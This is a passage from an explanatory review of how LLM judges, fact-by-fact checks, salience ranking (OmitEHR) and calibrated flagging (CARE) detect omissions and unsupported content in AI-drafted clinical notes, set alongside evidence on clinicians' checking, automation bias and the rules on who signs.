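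| Unsupported and missing content | yes/no, once | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Unsupported content | score, eight times | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Unsupported and missing content | score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The second of these four designs finds the most omissions, but it also flags nearly a third of intact notes. The other three flag notes with omissions hardly more often than intact ones.

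Judges miss false statements too. On a separate set of clinical texts in which physicians had labelled the errors, the last design in the table found 51% of them at a 10% false-alarm rate. That task was harder in one respect, because the judge had no source to check the text against.

### Turning an absence into a question

An omission leaves nothing in the extraction for a judge or a human reader to check. To find one, the judge would have to go through the source, decide which facts matter and look for each of them in the extraction. The prompt "Is anything missing?" doesn't spell out those steps.

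Rewording the judges' instructions helped very little. One judge, which Fox and colleagues' company uses in its product, had the line "omissions are NOT errors" in its instructions. Deleting the line changed its score on omissions from 0.518 to 0.505, and telling it to report omissions raised the score only to 0.556. The team also used a program that repeatedly rewrites a judge's instructions and keeps the versions that score better. The resulting improvements disappeared on new consultations under the judges' standard settings.

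Checking facts one at a time worked better. Fox and colleagues' procedure has four steps:

1. List the clinically relevant facts in the transcript, without looking at the note. There were about 39 per consultation.
2. Drop unsupported and duplicate facts, and grade the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. For each fact, check whether the note contains it.
4. Flag the note if any critical fact is absent.

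For the chest-pain extraction, the judge would have to answer "Does it include the troponin test due at 13:00?" instead of "Is anything missing?"

On the full benchmark, this procedure found 24.6% of the notes with omissions, with a 2.7% false-alarm rate. A single prompt that told the model to list the facts and then check them found 36.9% of them, with a 6.2% false-alarm rate. The rewriting program had produced that prompt earlier, but the prompt worked well only after the team let the model reason at length before answering.

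The list alone accounts for about a third of the improvement. When the team gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, the judge's paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.634. Requiring a separate answer for each fact on a similar list raised it to 0.786.

Averaging the separate answers would lose much of this gain. One missing fact in about 38 barely changes the average, so notes with an omission still contained 92.9% of the listed facts on average, compared with 95.3% for intact notes. In a test on part of the benchmark, flagging notes with a low average found 7.6% of omissions, while flagging notes missing any critical fact found 20.6%. Both methods used the same answers and had a false-alarm rate of 2.1%.

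To see what these rates would mean in use, suppose a hospital has 1,000 notes and 200 of them have an omission.

| Check | Notes with omissions flagged (of 200) | Intact notes flagged (of 800) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary yes/no judge, run eight times | 85 | 257 | 25% |
| Fact-by-fact procedure | 49 | 22 | 69% |
| Single prompt that lists facts first | 74 | 50 | 60% |

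The ordinary judge's flags are little better than picking notes at random, since 20% of all notes have an omission. The other two checks are useful, but they miss 151 and 126 of the 200.

The fact-by-fact procedure costs about 45 cents per note, ten times as much as the single prompt. It also identifies the missing fact, whereas the single prompt returns only a score, so the reader has to search for the problem. But the procedure may overstate how serious an omission is. A physician on the team regraded ten of the facts that had triggered a flag and at first considered only one critical. After seeing more context, the physician considered six critical and all ten clinically relevant.

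In 57 cases, the note still mentioned the missing fact under another heading. The procedure caught none of these errors, and the single prompt caught four. Such an error may not matter much in a narrative note, because someone who reads to the end will find the fact. It matters more in an extraction, because a prescribing program that reads the allergy field won't find an allergy listed only under past medical history.

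The fact-by-fact procedure was also worse than ordinary judges at spotting false content (0.661, against 0.939 for the last design in the table of judges). An invented allergy doesn't remove anything from the list, so a hospital would need a separate check for unsupported entries.

### How far the benchmark can be trusted

Fox and colleagues sell evaluation tools, and they designed the fact-by-fact procedure themselves. They took ten notes on which the procedure disagreed with the best ordinary judge. A physician who didn't know which verdict was which sided with the procedure every time, but that physician was one of the paper's authors. The team has published its data and prompts, and it cites a separate academic group, DeLucia and colleagues, who found that judges did little better than chance at assessing whether medical chatbots' answers were complete.

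Judges that a hospital could use now may perform better than these eight designs, which Fox and colleagues ran with reasoning switched off to keep them cheap and fast. Letting a plain judge reason at length raised its paired discrimination on omissions from 0.570 to 0.670. A different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 20% of omissions at a 2% false-alarm rate with a plain prompt and minimal reasoning. Both judges still did much better on false content than on omissions.

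The methods also behaved differently on real output. The team ran them on 261 notes from three commercial products, where an earlier audit had confirmed omissions in 87. The single prompt flagged 85% of the notes with omissions, but also 44% of the others. When the team reset the cut-off for these notes to give a 5% false-alarm rate, the prompt flagged only 32% of the notes with omissions. Some of the false alarms were probably real omissions that the audit had missed. Anyone who installs such a judge should therefore set its cut-off using their own records.

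None of the notes contained structured fields, so the benchmark doesn't test extractions directly. A schema might make a judge's work easier, because its fields already define some of what to check. For example, if the field for tests still due is empty, a judge can check whether the source mentions one.

### Learning from old summaries

Listing and grading every fact is expensive when the source is a whole hospital stay. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, published in November, avoid most of that cost by learning from summaries that clinicians wrote in the past. Their method works as follows:

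1. **Collect old records.** The team took 5,000 internal medicine admissions, each with the account of the hospital stay that a clinician had written for the discharge summary.
2. **Label the sentences.** GPT-5-mini marked each of 2.9 million sentences in the notes as directly stated in the clinician's account, indirectly reflected in it or absent from it.
3. **Learn salience.** A much smaller model learned to predict which sentences a clinician's account would reflect. Lin and colleagues call this property salience.
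4. **Rank the new record.** For a new patient, the trained model ranks every sentence in the notes, and the system keeps the top 100.
5. **Check coverage.** A language model checks whether the new summary covers each of the 100. The sentences it doesn't cover become candidate omissions, with the most salient first.

For a new patient, only the last step needs a large language model, so a check takes under 20 seconds and costs 3 to 13 cents.

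Two clinicians independently reviewed the top ten candidates for each of 25 model-written summaries, along with ten per summary from a version in which GPT-5-mini judged the importance of every sentence. The clinicians did not know which system had produced which candidate.

| | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini judges importance |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates reviewed | 250 | 250 |
| Confirmed by at least one clinician | 141 (56.4%) | 83 (33.2%) |
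| Confirmed by both clinicians | 71 (28.4%) | 17 (6.8%) |
| Summaries with an omission that both confirmed | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

OmitEHR was clearly better, but the clinicians disagreed on whether 70 of the 250 candidates belonged in a summary, which accounts for the gap between 56.4% and 28.4%. The confirmation rates may also be too high, because each candidate came with a short model-written explanation of its context. Lin and colleagues didn't mix in unimportant sentences to test whether the reviewers would reject them.

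The study also doesn't show how many omissions OmitEHR misses. By GPT-5-mini's labels, an average admission in the test set had about 220 salient sentences, so the top 100 couldn't include them all. Many of those sentences probably repeat the same facts, which makes this limit less serious. To count the missed omissions, clinicians would have to read whole records, which average about 580 sentences each.

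A more basic problem is that OmitEHR learns from clinicians' past summaries, so it also learns their habits of leaving things out. Suppose a hospital's doctors often forget to mention that a radiologist recommended a repeat scan for a small lung nodule. The model will learn that such sentences rarely appear in summaries and rank them low, so it probably won't flag the omission in a new summary. The clinicians' review couldn't reveal this, because they judged only the candidates that OmitEHR had ranked highly.

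### Choosing how much to miss

Any system that lists possible omissions needs a cut-off that keeps the list short enough for the clinician to read without hiding too many real omissions. In *CARE* (June 2026), Bedi, Lin and colleagues set the cut-off by deciding in advance what share of omissions they would accept missing.

GPT-5-mini judges each source sentence five times, rating how important it is and whether the summary covers it. The importance score is the average of the five ratings, with "essential" counting as 1, "relevant" as 0.5 and "not relevant" as 0. For example, three ratings of "essential" and two of "relevant" give 0.8. A second score from 0 to 1 measures how likely the sentence is to be missing from the summary. CARE shows the sentence to the clinician if both scores reach their thresholds.

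The team sets the thresholds using documents in which the larger GPT-5 has labelled the omissions. It tries pairs of thresholds in a fixed order, from loose to strict, and keeps those for which a statistical test gives 95% confidence that, on average, no more than 15% of a document's omissions would stay hidden. From these it chooses the pair that shows the fewest sentences. The test needs at least 19 labelled documents, because with 18 even a perfect result gives a p-value of 0.85^18, or 5.4%, which is above the 5% limit.

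The importance and coverage thresholds need to be set together. When Bedi and colleagues set the importance threshold properly but added a coverage threshold without testing it, 19% to 50% of omissions stayed hidden.

CARE met its target on all five collections of documents. The table gives the four clinical ones.

| Source | Sentences in the source | Sentences shown to the clinician | Share of labelled omissions shown |
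|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray findings | 7.9 | 2.1 (26%) | 90% |
| Consultation transcripts | 52.0 | 15.2 (29%) | 89% |
| Hospital notes from a public dataset | 115.3 | 71.4 (62%) | 90% |
| Notes from one hospital's own records | 358.5 | 235.8 (66%) | 91% |

This saves useful reading time when the source is short, but it doesn't help much with long sources because the clinician still has to read about two-thirds of the record. Most of that burden comes from how omissions were labelled. In the longest records, GPT-5 had marked 61% of all source sentences as important and missing, although a summary one-tenth the length of its source could hardly have included them. Defining an omission more narrowly, such as a missing fact that would change what the reader does next, would probably shorten the list considerably.

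CARE also flags statements in the summary that the source may not support, and this part is less demanding. It flagged 8–24% of summary sentences and caught 83–95% of the hallucinations that GPT-5 had labelled. In 46 documents that clinicians had labelled, it caught 88% of the hallucinated sentences.

The 15% target is an average over many documents, so it doesn't guarantee that limit for any particular patient. Between 56% and 94% of the long documents still had at least one hidden omission. Whether the target is met also depends on who labels the omissions. On consultation notes, 6.7% of omissions stayed hidden according to one clinician's labels and 21.0% according to another's.

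### Automatic grades that match physicians' ratings

Model judges appear to do much better when they rate whole summaries. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave several models the same notes, summaries and PDSQI-9 instructions that seven physicians had used. The best judge was OpenAI's o3-mini, prompted with five worked examples. Across 40 test summaries, its ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with the physicians' median ratings. Each summary took the model 22 seconds and cost 5 cents, while the physicians took about ten minutes.

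Reasoning before answering seemed to help. The physicians gave one summary a median rating of 2 for how well it synthesized the patient's information. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, gave it a 5 for "excellent synthesis". The reasoning model o3-mini gave it a 2 because it listed separate facts without bringing them together. Having several judges discuss their ratings slightly lowered agreement, to 0.768. In one case, the discussion ended after two judges gave a 5 for organization, although o3-mini working alone had given a 3, as the physicians had.

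Croxford and colleagues' result is compatible with Fox and colleagues' because the tasks are different. A judge could agree with physicians by telling summaries with deliberate mistakes from good ones, without having to find one missing fact in an otherwise complete note. The 0.818 also covers ratings for several qualities together, so a judge could do well on brevity and citations while missing omissions. Some of the researchers work for Epic, a large supplier of electronic record systems, and would benefit from a cheap way to check summaries.

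*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (2026) reports even closer agreement on answers to patients' questions about surgery. The judge and physicians chose the same category out of four for 93.1% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.852. This supports using judges where the criteria are explicit, but it is little evidence of how well they can check an extraction against a long record.

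Automatic grading is therefore promising for comparing two versions of a system across hundreds of summaries. It is less useful to a doctor checking one patient's summary, because the doctor can't tell from a 3 for thoroughness which fact is missing.

### What clinicians miss

The signing clinician can't be relied on to catch the remaining errors either. In the experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians missed at least two-thirds of the errors planted in drafted messages to patients.

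Those physicians didn't have the source document alongside the draft, which makes errors harder to find. In Bedi and colleagues' study, three clinicians did have it, and spent more than 11 minutes on each document. Working without flags, they highlighted 50.4% of the omissions that GPT-5 had labelled. They may have seen some of the other omitted facts and considered them unimportant. In the published studies that Fox and colleagues collected, people's detection rates range from about 25% to 92%, depending on the task and on whether they had the source.

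A person and a model can still be useful together if they make different mistakes, as they mostly did in the endometriosis study. Suppose a clinician catches half of all omissions, a model judge catches 37%, and the two catch them independently. Together they would miss 0.50 × 0.63, or about 32% of omissions. They would miss more if the same omissions were hard for both.

### Automation bias

People also check less carefully when a computer has already given an answer. Automation bias, first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion and disregard evidence against it.

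*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build the radiologists' confidence, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
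|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists did much worse when the suggestion was wrong. The effect might be smaller for an extraction if the clinician opens the note, because a dose written there usually isn't open to interpretation the way a mammogram is. The review also suggests that fluent text may lead people to trust it more than its accuracy deserves, though the studies it covers hadn't tested this directly.

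Not all clinicians over-rely on AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 57 studies, ten of which described over-reliance or related biases. Other studies in the review found clinicians who dismissed alerts, or who lost trust after seeing the system make a mistake even though it was performing as well as expected.

Surveys suggest that many clinicians know they should check the output but don't always do so. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 126 professionals at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used tools such as ChatGPT for clinical documents at least weekly. On average, these users said they checked 70% of the output line by line. Nearly two-thirds had found at least one error that could have affected a patient. Those who trusted the tools more tended to check less (correlation −0.31). These figures are self-reported, and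 fewer than half of the invited staff took part, so the true rate of checking could well be lower.

British GPs who use note-drafting software vary even more in how much they correct. In *Ambient AI in primary care* (2026), 41% of 141 users said they corrected nearly all of the generated documentation, and 16% said they corrected a tenth of it or less. Some of this difference may reflect preferences about wording rather than how carefully the GPs check.

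The signing clinician also cannot check some output. One physician interviewed for *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* (2026) assumed that the software accurately recorded consultations in languages the physician didn't speak.

### The time that checking takes

Careful checking can use up the time that the software was meant to save. Physicians in *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* needed about ten minutes to rate each summary. At that rate, a doctor with 20 patients would spend more than three hours a day on checking. Signing takes less time than filling in a rating form, but a thorough check still requires reading the source, which is most of the work.

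Evidence from ordinary practice is consistent with this. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* includes a study of 10,679 replies to patients' messages, in which physicians with access to GPT-4's drafts spent longer reading, spent no less time replying, and sent longer replies. In the interviews about note-drafting software, several physicians said that reviewing the notes reduced the gain in efficiency.

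### Directing the clinician's attention

Nobody can recheck every fact, so a hospital has to decide what clinicians should check. Links to the source, flags on doubtful content and audits of a sample all help, but they catch different errors. The table applies them to the chest-pain extraction.

| Method | The father's heart attack, listed as the patient's | The missing 13:00 troponin test |
|---|---|---|
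| Link from each entry to the source | One click shows the word "Father" | There is no entry to click on |
| Flags from a model judge | The judge may flag the entry as unsupported | A fact-by-fact check may name the test |
| Audit of a sample | Found only if this record is in the sample | Found only if this record is in the sample |

Links are the easiest to justify because they let clinicians check an entry faster and still reach their own conclusions. They are most useful for entries such as doses and allergies, where an error could cause serious harm.

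Flags can also point to omissions, but there is little evidence that they improve the final document. Bedi and colleagues tested CARE's flags in a small randomized study in which three clinicians highlighted missing content and edited the summaries. The clinicians completed 75 reviews, 37 with flags and 38 without.

| | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions that the clinician highlighted or CARE flagged | 50.4% | 79.0% |
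| Omissions that the clinician highlighted | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The rise from 50.4% to 79.0% counts every omission that CARE flagged, even if the clinician ignored the flag. The clinicians' own highlighting rose by only about ten points, which could be chance (p = 0.08). When a model checked the edited summaries, omissions had fallen by similar amounts with and without flags. Clinicians also edited flagged hallucinations about as often as unflagged ones. The flags therefore showed clinicians more omissions without slowing them down, but the study doesn't establish that the flags led to better summaries.

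Flags could also make automation bias worse if clinicians assume that everything without a flag is correct. In this study they didn't seem to, since they found another 22.3% of the omissions that CARE hadn't flagged. But they knew they were in an experiment about omissions, and a doctor at the end of a shift might stop checking after the last flag. One precaution is to require clinicians to check a few high-risk fields directly, such as allergies and current medication, whether or not the judge has flagged them.

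An audit is the only one of the three that measures how well the whole process works, including the clinician's check. Suppose a hospital audits 100 signed extractions and finds a clinically significant error in eight. The true rate is probably between 4% and 15%. If the hospital has kept the unsigned drafts and 20 of them contained such an error, the clinicians fully corrected 12 and missed something in eight. An audit can also show which fields most often contain errors and so most need links and flags. It does little for the patients whose records are already signed, however, unless someone corrects the errors it finds.

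### What the rules require of the person who signs

The law leaves much of this to hospitals and professional bodies. As Stoiacovici and colleagues explain, the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act classifies healthcare systems by risk and requires makers of general-purpose models to be transparent about them. Data-protection law, professional standards and hospital policy, rather than the Act, govern a clinician's informal use of a public chatbot to draft a letter. If an audit finds errors, a hospital in England could record them in the hazard log that NHS England's guidance calls for.

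In practice, the clinician who signs is largely responsible for the content, often with little preparation. Stoiacovici and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 1,005 British GPs in which a quarter used chatbots at work, and 95% of those users had received no professional training in them. They recommend that hospitals specify how staff should check AI-drafted documents and monitor whether they do. For an extraction, such a policy could list the fields the clinician must compare with the source before signing.
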